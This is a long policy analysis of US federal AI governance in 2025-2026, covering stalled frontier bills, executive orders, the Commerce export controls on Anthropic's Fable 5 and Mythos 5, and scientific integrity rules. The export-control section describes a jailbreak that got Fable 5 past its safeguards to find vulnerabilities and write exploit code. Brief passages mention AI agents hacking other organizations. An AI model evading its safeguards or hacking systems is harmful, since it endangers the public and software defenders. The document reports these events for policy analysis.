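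The FRONTIER Act would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a report on its abilities and risks. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court.

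The bill would also give the executive branch the legal authority it now lacks, by letting a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write binding rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. The Under Secretary would have 180 days for each of the first three sets of rules, but the usual periods for White House review and public comment alone add up to more than that.

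Private organizations licensed by the Under Secretary would do much of the technical work, and each of the very largest developers would have to hire one to assess its safety measures. The government would not have to employ hundreds of specialists, but it would still need enough to tell good assessors from bad ones. The developers would also be choosing and paying their own assessors. The sponsors evidently saw the danger in this, since the bill requires Congress's audit office to report every year on how independent the assessors are.

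Congress did not pass the bill before the November elections. In September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development but saw no quick path to a law. By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

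### What Congress did pass

The main exception is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement. The Senate passed the act unanimously, and only two members of the House voted against it.

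The act is a binding federal rule written partly for AI, so the federal government has not been entirely inactive. But it regulates people who publish images and the platforms that host them, and places no duties on developers of frontier models. It also avoided most of the disputes that stopped broader bills. The harm was easy to understand, the victims included schoolchildren, Melania Trump campaigned for the act, and legislators did not have to decide how dangerous AI might become.

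In January 2026 the Senate also passed a bill that would let victims sue people who make or distribute sexual deepfakes of them. The House had not passed it by August, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 coordinated federal research on AI but set no rules for companies.

### After the midterms

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control on January 3, 2027. Any bill not enacted by then expires, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it.

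Leading Democrats say they want to act. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for majority leader that Democrats had a "two-year audition" on affordability, accountability and AI safety (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). His letter asks for outside evaluation of AI models and clear rules for holding companies accountable. It also suggests that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors on their own. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, proposed mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

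The elections also gave some evidence on whether AI affects how people vote. In NBC's exit poll, which Hickok and Rotenberg cite, 56% of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two, some may have been thinking mainly of data centers' effect on their electricity bills.

Democrats will still need Republican votes. Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills. President Trump could then veto a bill that passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 votes in a full Senate, so 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans. Londono (2026) welcomes this constraint in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, and expects that the threat of a veto could lead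 Congress to a lighter law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

### Congress's lost technical advisers

Few members of Congress have technical training, so they depend on others to explain AI to them. Congress once had its own office for advice on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment. It created the office in 1972, partly because members were tired of relying on the executive branch's experts when judging that branch's projects.

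Congressional committees requested studies from the Office of Technology Assessment, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to approve each one. The staff then worked with an outside panel that usually included both companies and their critics. Each report described several policies Congress could adopt and their likely effects, but did not recommend one. The office produced about 750 reports. A 1985 report found that the law gave electronic mail little clear protection from surveillance, and the following year Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act.

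Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to begin with Congress's own budget. The office cost roughly $20 million a year, and few voters would miss it. Critics complained that its studies duplicated work done elsewhere and took too long, often more than a year. Some conservatives had considered it biased since the 1980s, when it published skeptical reports on President Reagan's missile defense program. Several Republicans tried to save it, but Congress ended its funding in 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen it by restoring the funding.

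Other bodies have taken over parts of the work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, began assessing technologies in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service writes background papers and answers members' questions. Privately funded fellowships place scientists and engineers in congressional offices, which adds expertise but leaves some of it dependent on donors.

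Many people close to Congress think this is too little. Hickok told a House committee in March 2023 that the government lacked the expertise to manage the changes AI was bringing. Hickenlooper has proposed a special Senate committee on AI with its own resources, and Van Hollen wants a joint committee of both chambers.

However, the FRONTIER Act suggests that Congress can write a detailed AI bill despite a shortage of advice. A bill needs only a few knowledgeable drafters, and Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. The shortage probably matters more for the hundreds of members who have to judge a bill they didn't write. If a company tells them a required test is useless and a safety group tells them it is essential, they have few neutral people to ask, and waiting can seem sensible. This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to point to an AI bill that failed for this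 reason. Congress also passed complicated technology laws soon after the office closed, including the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the children's online privacy law of 1998.

### Preemption, money and China

The dispute over preemption explains Congress's failures in 2025 and 2026 better than a lack of expertise does. AI companies want one set of national rules, while many Democrats and safety groups want federal rules that states can add to. Each side prefers the present situation to the other's bill, because the companies face no general federal law and their critics keep the state laws. A compromise like the Great American AI Act would make both give up something they already have, so it drew opponents from both sides. Even in a Republican Congress, Cruz did not count on a majority for preemption, saying "We'll see where the votes are in Congress" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol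 Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

Preemption also helped stop a general privacy law. In 2022 a House committee approved one by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the House floor. Californians, including Speaker Nancy Pelosi, objected that it would override their state's stronger protections. Preemption is a weaker explanation for the failure of the AI bills of 2023 and 2024. States had passed few AI laws by then, and bills on deepfakes in elections mostly failed for other reasons.

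Industry lobbying is another possible explanation. Popli (2026) reported in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* that Van Hollen wants to change Senate procedure so that bills opposed by powerful companies can't be stalled indefinitely. In late 2025, Forbes described a $150 million lobbying war over state AI laws. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025, largely for the 2026 elections. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

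These sums are evidence that AI companies care about the outcome and disagree about it, but not that money decided any vote. The industry's clearest goal in 2025 was to block state laws, and it lost in the Senate by 99 to 1. But lobbyists generally find it easier to stop a bill than to pass one, because they can stop it at any stage. A bill that dies in committee gets no recorded floor vote, so the influence of money on the AI bills is hard to measure.

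Politicians in both parties fear losing to China in AI. In November 2025, Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a resolution on preserving American dominance in AI. Coons said that American prosperity and safety depend on winning "the AI race" (Office of Senator Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). The argument is that if rules slowed American developers while Chinese developers carried on, the United States could lose economically and militarily without making anyone safer.

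This fear seems to have shaped AI bills more than it has stopped them. Obernolte presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to keep the United States ahead, and the bill puts its heaviest duties on a few of the richest developers. The race with China can also be a reason for some rules. Both 2026 proposals covered protecting model weights from theft, which would make it harder for China to copy American models.

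Finally, most bills fail. Fewer than 2% of the more than 15,000 bills introduced in 2023 and 2024 became law. At that rate, 60 AI bills would produce about one law, which is close to what happened. The comparison is rough because Congress often folds small bills into large ones, so the true success rate is higher. Still, the failure of a particular AI bill needs little special explanation. AI bills are also harder to pass because legislators have to agree on what they are regulating. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that disputes over definitions and scope have often obstructed legislation. Between June and July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan changed which developers their main rules would cover.

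### What the timing can show

The timing counts against part of the distrust explanation. The changes of 2025 can't have caused Congress's failure to pass a general AI law in 2023 and 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the scientific integrity policies that the Gold Standard Science order later targeted were still in place. Members also didn't become less ambitious afterwards, since the most detailed bipartisan plan for regulating frontier developers came in July 2026, more than a year after the order.

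This evidence is limited because two years is a short time to regulate a new technology. The European Union took about three years to adopt its AI Act after the European Commission proposed it in 2021. Congress's failure to pass a general AI law in 2023 and 2024 might therefore have been a normal delay that would have ended by now under different conditions. Weaker government science could also cause harm later, when an agency has to turn a statute into rules.

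Public distrust of Washington is much older than the changes of 2025, so it could have contributed to all of these failures. But Congress passed major regulatory laws while trust was falling in the early 1970s, and it passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, when trust was already very low. That act tightened the rules for banks and created a consumer protection agency. Congress passed it after a financial crisis, when Democrats had large majorities and the president wanted the law. In 2027, Congress will probably have smaller majorities and work with a president who prefers light regulation.

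Distrust between politicians may matter more than distrust among voters. Under the FRONTIER Act, Democrats would give up state laws they like in exchange for federal ones that the Commerce Department would administer. In November 2026 Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to become Speaker, promised an investigation into what he called a "corrupt abuse of power" by the department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, over the chipmaker Nvidia. Democrats who believe this accusation have good reason to keep the state laws, even if they think federal rules would be better in principle. To reassure such skeptics, the bill would let state attorneys general enforce many of its requirements. Giving the rulemaking power to an official outside the Commerce Secretary's control might reassure them more, but President Trump would then have to sign a law creating a regulator more independent of his administration.

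## How White House priorities changed, and what was done without new rules

Congress has passed no general AI law, so presidents have made most federal AI policy, usually by executive order. An executive order directs federal agencies. It can bind companies only where a statute already gives the president or an agency that power, and the next president can revoke it in a day.

### The 2023 order and its revocation

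President Biden's AI order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from companies for national defense. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose them too. The order did not require a model to pass any test, and it gave no official the power to block a release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

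President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In it, he told his advisers to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order and to write an action plan, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

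The revocation deprived the government of information more than control, since most of the lapsed duties were duties to report. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls the Biden policies "overreaching and harmful", but it is hard to see how a quarterly report could have harmed some of the richest companies in the world. The better objections were that reporting could grow into licensing, and that Congress had not written the Defense Production Act for routine reports on software.

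The Commerce Department also abandoned an export rule from Biden's last days in office, which would have limited exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful models. In May 2025 it said the rule "would have stifled American innovation and saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A year later the department used a letter to impose much broader export controls on two models.

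### The action plan of July 2025

The AI Action Plan presented AI as a race the United States had to win and argued that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It told agencies to find and remove rules that held the technology back.

The plan still called for the government to study what AI models can do, but without placing any duty on developers. NIST's testing center was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. NIST was also to help other agencies run their own evaluations. In addition, it was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

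The administration has been willing to impose binding rules on some uses of AI, and has objected mainly to restrictions on developing and releasing models. In July 2025 Trump barred federal agencies from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", which put pressure on developers through the government's purchases. In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress for legislation to protect children. Services that minors are likely to use would have to check ages and include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

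### The order of June 2, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the June order on AI to that announcement.

Administration officials disagreed about how strict the order should be. Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because he feared that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of early access to new models, which the final order cut to 30.

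The text in the Federal Register puts security agencies in charge. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The Commerce Department, through NIST, was only one of the bodies they had to consult. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury also had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government coordinate to find and fix software flaws.

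The NSA is a reasonable choice for this work because it knows a great deal about cyberattacks and can handle secrets. But whether a model is covered depends only on its "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help design a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

The order's binding instructions apply to the government. CISA was to issue directives on cyber defense that civilian agencies must follow, and the attorney general was to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Michael Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), sees the order and a national security memorandum of June 6 as a turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance". The administration then took a step more forceful than anything in the order.

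### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending computer systems, while Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was for the general public. Within three days the government had forced both off the market. The dates below come from Anthropic's announcements and the accounts by Mayer Brown and Axios discussed in this section.

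| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for foreign access; Anthropic shuts off both models |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts trusted partners using Mythos 5; OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to a small group only |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| July 9 | OpenAI's date for the public launch of GPT-5.6 |

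Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to the models, including foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern.

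#### The legal authority

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce tell a company it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

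Commerce often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was new in several ways. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill to give the department power over remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power. Finally, Commerce used a regulation about the spies of a few countries as the basis for a ban on all foreigners, wherever they were.

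An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department then withdrew the controls, leaving no directive for a court to strike down. The government's reading of the statute is therefore a weak precedent. This or another administration could use it again, but a company with more time and a stronger reason to fight might defeat it.

#### The technical evidence

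The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities by asking in a particular way, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic examined Amazon's report and gave the same tasks to weaker models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it says that several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all of them, even the small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat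 the comparison.

The administration could reply that its concern was the bypass of the safeguards, not the particular vulnerabilities. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts, and that only safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. If outsiders got past the safeguards within days, others might get further. Mayer Brown thinks the fear that foreign military intelligence would want the model had a factual basis. But supporting this fear required evidence that the method could be extended to dangerous tasks, and Anthropic says the government never showed it any. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons at the time.

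In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official gave a somewhat different reason, blaming "recklessness" in how Anthropic had responded to the problems. On this account, the company's conduct mattered as well as the flaw. Relations were already bad because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Just Security notes that this led some people to suspect the government of singling the company out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against that, although OpenAI was treated more gently.

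#### Who decided

Lutnick signed the letter, but he did not decide alone. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for testing AI. Bessent was also in a dispute with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

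*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI news site Transformer, describes the decision as the outcome of a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, in which the testing center was peripheral. It reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Most of these accounts rely on unnamed sources, who may have wanted to make one official look better than another. But the accounts agree that no single agency was clearly in charge, even though ten days earlier the president had signed an order assigning responsibilities.

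#### How the government reversed it

Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and other executives met Lutnick, and officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Bloomberg's sources in a story carried by Fortune (2026). Access to Mythos 5 was restored first, on June 26, for American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Although it was the version with fewer safeguards, the government could vet these users one by one, which it could not do with the public.

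For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, and that government testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes the model a little worse for people who repair software.

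On June 30 Lutnick announced that the controls "are withdrawn", citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. The same day, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. The company presented these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals, but it made them after 18 days under a binding order, so they were voluntary in a fairly limited sense.

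### The delay of GPT-5.6

Anthropic had received an order, but OpenAI received only a request. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Its source said the offices asked because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

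OpenAI agreed but said it did not want this to become the normal way to release models. The company said customers first needed government clearance (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions while the testing center examined the model. On July 7 the company announced that everyone would get GPT-5.6 that Thursday, about two weeks after the limited release.

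The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. This was legally correct, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's main product off the market in one evening, and a company in that position would think hard before refusing a request from the same officials.

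The official also cited the June order as barring mandatory licenses. The order itself doesn't authorize them, but it doesn't stop an agency from using another law to impose one, as Commerce did to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Fast action without a settled procedure

The Anthropic case is the best evidence that the federal government can act on a frontier model. The Commerce Department took one off the market in a few hours, without a new statute. It could move this fast because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The department therefore did not have to propose a rule, take public comments or publish a cost-benefit analysis, and a court would have had less scope to find its decision arbitrary.

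The same exemption explains much of what went wrong. The steps it let Commerce skip are slow, but they force an agency to state its reasons and answer objections before it acts. Anthropic answered that weaker models could do the same things, which a competent tester could have checked in days. Commerce heard this answer only after shutting off a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use. In a real emergency it may be right to act first and check afterwards, but the company and the public still need to know what would end the emergency.

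Export control law is also poorly suited to many of the dangers of AI. It concerns foreigners, and the directive left Americans free to use both models. The directive protected against domestic misuse only by accident, because Anthropic could not verify users' nationality. If it had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access. It is also unclear how an export license could deal with a model that behaves dangerously on its own inside the company that built it.

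The government also depended on luck for its information. It had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but it learned of the jailbreak from Amazon. A reporting duty like the one in Biden's order would probably not have caught this flaw, because Anthropic didn't know about it either. With a duty to report serious jailbreaks after release, officials might have learned of the next one and had a standard for judging it. As Anthropic pointed out, neither the industry nor the government had an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was.

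The FRONTIER Act's procedure for suspending dangerous models shows what a settled process might look like. Commerce could have acted just as quickly under the bill, and its 18-day directive to Anthropic would have fitted within the time limit for a provisional order. But the Secretary would have had to show an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Amazon report, as Anthropic describes it, would have fallen far short of showing one.

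Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. The administration could have asked Congress for such a statute. Just Security warned that without broader safety rules, Commerce might have no option except private directives to one company at a time. In June 2026, the government had legal authority it could stretch and experts who could test a model, but it had no standard for deciding when a model was too dangerous and no clear chain of responsibility. It could have created both, at least in part, without Congress, so their absence was due in large part to earlier choices.

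### The unpublished testing framework

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to create a more regular process. On August 4, the White House reviewed the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Only the companies that might take part would know the details.

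The order requires classified tests of models' hacking ability. Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing the exact tasks could help a developer train a model to pass them or show an attacker what the government worries about. But officials could publish who runs the tests, how long they take, what happens after a bad result and whether a company can object, without revealing the tasks. Senate Democrats complained that day about the administration's lack of clarity on AI governance, according to Gioino (2026), *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*.

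Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the framework works. If a developer releases a model early, outsiders can't know whether it followed the framework. Nor can the public check whether the framework is better than the improvisation of June, though it may well be, since officials and companies at least discussed it beforehand. A smaller company that expects to build a powerful model next year can't prepare for a procedure it has never seen.

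### The self-policing pact

By September, AI companies had disclosed several incidents of AI agents hacking other organizations, and Americans were increasingly worried. Trump responded with the accord of September 29. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters that day (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He was praising what he thought the companies were already doing, though news reports have since described the remark as a request.

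The accord commits each company to "robust internal controls", an outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The outside auditor was probably the accord's main addition, and the value of the audits depends on who chooses the auditor and who gets to read the results.

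Vice President JD Vance also spoke that day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said "we're leading by a lot." He described AI as a contest with China in which there would be no "second place". The two governments had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump did not want to cooperate much further because the United States was ahead.

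These are serious reasons. If a few months' lead in AI brings a lasting military or economic advantage, even a modest delay could do serious harm, and the companies know more about their models than any regulator. Rules written for the models of 2024 might also have been useless for those of 2026. But the lead also supports caution, since a country that is ahead "by a lot" can more safely spend a few weeks on testing. The administration accepted such a delay for GPT-5.6.

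Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much when the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal's point about the race is the hardest objection to answer, because a company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a voluntary pact can't guarantee that the others will wait.

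The accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". If the companies set up auditors and internal controls, Congress could later make the same practices compulsory at little extra cost to them. But a voluntary pact can also delay a law by making it seem unnecessary. Which happens will depend partly on whether anyone checks that the companies keep their promises.

### The Super Intelligence Force

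Trump said on September 29 that he would name someone to oversee the accord and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, as reported in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The force has four members and is led by Jay Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

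A coordinator could fix one problem from June, when several officials competed to make the decisions. Clayton also has experience with a regulator that relies heavily on company disclosures and outside auditors. But the Force's stated task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI while protecting Americans' interests. The same four people will have to judge when safety is worth a delay, and Trump's announcement gave them no new legal power over developers.

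In early November the White House said Trump had formally established the Force and commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to report on the risks of AI. The administration had still not said how it would monitor companies' compliance with the accord, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. The deadlines companies accepted in December make monitoring easier, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor.

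Another order from September 29 may matter for future rules. It directed agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Disputes over definitions have held up AI bills in Congress, so a workable definition would be useful. But one broad enough to cover all of AI would not help an agency decide which models to test.

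## How the rules protecting government science changed

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, much depended on whether the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found gave attackers anything they could not get from weaker models. Government testers have to answer technical questions like this, and their answers can embarrass a company or an administration. Scientific integrity policies determine who inside an agency may change an answer before anyone else sees it.

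The rules protecting government science are fairly recent. In the early 2000s Philip Cooney, a White House official who had previously lobbied for the oil industry, edited government climate reports to make the science seem less certain. President Obama told agencies in March 2009 to protect scientific work from politics, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued more detailed instructions in December 2010. Presidents Biden and Trump have each since rewritten the rules.

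### What Biden required in 2021

A week after taking office, President Biden told agencies in *Restoring Trust in Government Through Scientific Integrity and Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021) to ban "improper political interference" in research and to prevent the suppression or distortion of findings. Each agency's policy had to cover all employees, including political appointees, and any contractors who did scientific work for it. Agencies had to set up procedures for investigating complaints, hearing appeals and settling disagreements about methods and conclusions, and had to publish the number of investigations every year.

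Biden required every agency to put a senior career employee in charge of its scientific integrity policy. Career employees are harder to fire than political appointees, so they have less to fear if they rule against an appointee.

The memorandum also served political aims. Biden wanted agencies to choose integrity officials partly for their experience with "equitable, inclusive, and participatory practices". Agencies had to look for conflicts with the new principles in the reports and data they had issued since January 20, 2017, the day Trump first took office. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) met the deadlines for the required reviews of its website and its need for outside advisers, according to its *Biden-Harris Administration Scientific Integrity Actions* (2023).

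The federal AI testing center is part of NIST, so NIST's policy covers its work. Under NIST's *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024), agency officials, including press officers, could not ask scientists to change how they presented a finding if that might make it less objective or accurate. Reviewers had to clear papers without unreasonable delay and could not censor them. Scientists could talk to reporters as NIST employees about their findings, but needed permission to comment on government policy. If an agency document relied heavily on a scientist's research, the scientist could check its scientific content.

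Political appointees could still choose which research NIST did. They could also point out real mistakes, such as a statistical error, but disliking a result did not justify trying to change it. The policy defined inappropriate influence as an attempt to shape scientific work against accepted methods and "without scientific justification".

Complaints went to NIST's scientific integrity officer, and the head of its laboratory programs normally made the final decision. The Commerce Department or an outside organization had to handle any complaint that involved the NIST director's office. NIST's leaders could not change the substance of the officer's annual report.

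The Commerce Department did not sign an updated policy until January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. The Trump administration then paused it, according to the department's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025). The 2021 reforms were therefore left almost untested at the department level, where political pressure on NIST would probably start.

### The Gold Standard Science order

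President Trump revoked Biden's memorandum and, on May 23, 2025, signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). It sets out nine principles, and few scientists would object to any of them. Research should be reproducible, transparent, collaborative and interdisciplinary, designed so that evidence could prove a hypothesis wrong, subject to unbiased peer review, and free of conflicts of interest. Scientists should be open about error and uncertainty, skeptical of their own findings, and willing to treat negative results as useful.

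The guidance OSTP published on June 23 defined each principle. OSTP (2025) described reproducibility as the ability of independent researchers to test a hypothesis "through multiple methods" and consistently confirm or refute it. This is more demanding than the definition many researchers use, which requires only that someone else can run the same analysis on the same data and get the same answer.

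The order also requires agencies to publish the data and analyses behind any scientific information likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important policies or business decisions. They must release the computer models they used, including the source code. There are exceptions for national security, personal data and confidential business information.

Employees who use science in a decision must document its uncertainties, including how they affect the results of any model. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only where the law requires it or where the assumptions are "otherwise pertinent". This could matter for AI because some arguments for testing frontier models concern disasters that may be improbable, such as a biological attack. The exceptions allow an agency to consider such disasters, especially if Congress passes a statute about catastrophic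 risk, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want. Without such a statute, a company could more easily argue that a rule relied on overly cautious assumptions.

Until agencies wrote new integrity policies, they had to follow the ones in force on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term. They also had to undo designations and organizational changes made under Biden's memorandum, which would include the designation of career integrity officials. Finally, they had to review regulations and scientific evaluations from the Biden years for conflicts with the new order, much as Biden had told them to review work from the Trump years.

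The most disputed part of the order is its enforcement process. Each agency head must choose a "senior appointee" to run the process for judging alleged violations. A senior appointee is a presidential appointee, someone acting in such a post, or a noncareer senior executive. The process must allow for correcting scientific information, and the appointee can refer employees who may also have broken agency rules to personnel officials for discipline. The appointee may consult scientific experts when setting up the process but does not have to. Unless a law requires otherwise, this process is the only way to bring a complaint under the order or the agency's policies on using and communicating science.

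The order forbids all employees, including appointees, to falsify research, and it defines falsification to include omitting results in a way that misrepresents the research. Employees' public statements must match the underlying analysis. New integrity policies should also protect employees who consider alternative scientific opinions. But the order lacks the 2021 memorandum's explicit ban on political interference.

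### Why the administration wanted new rules

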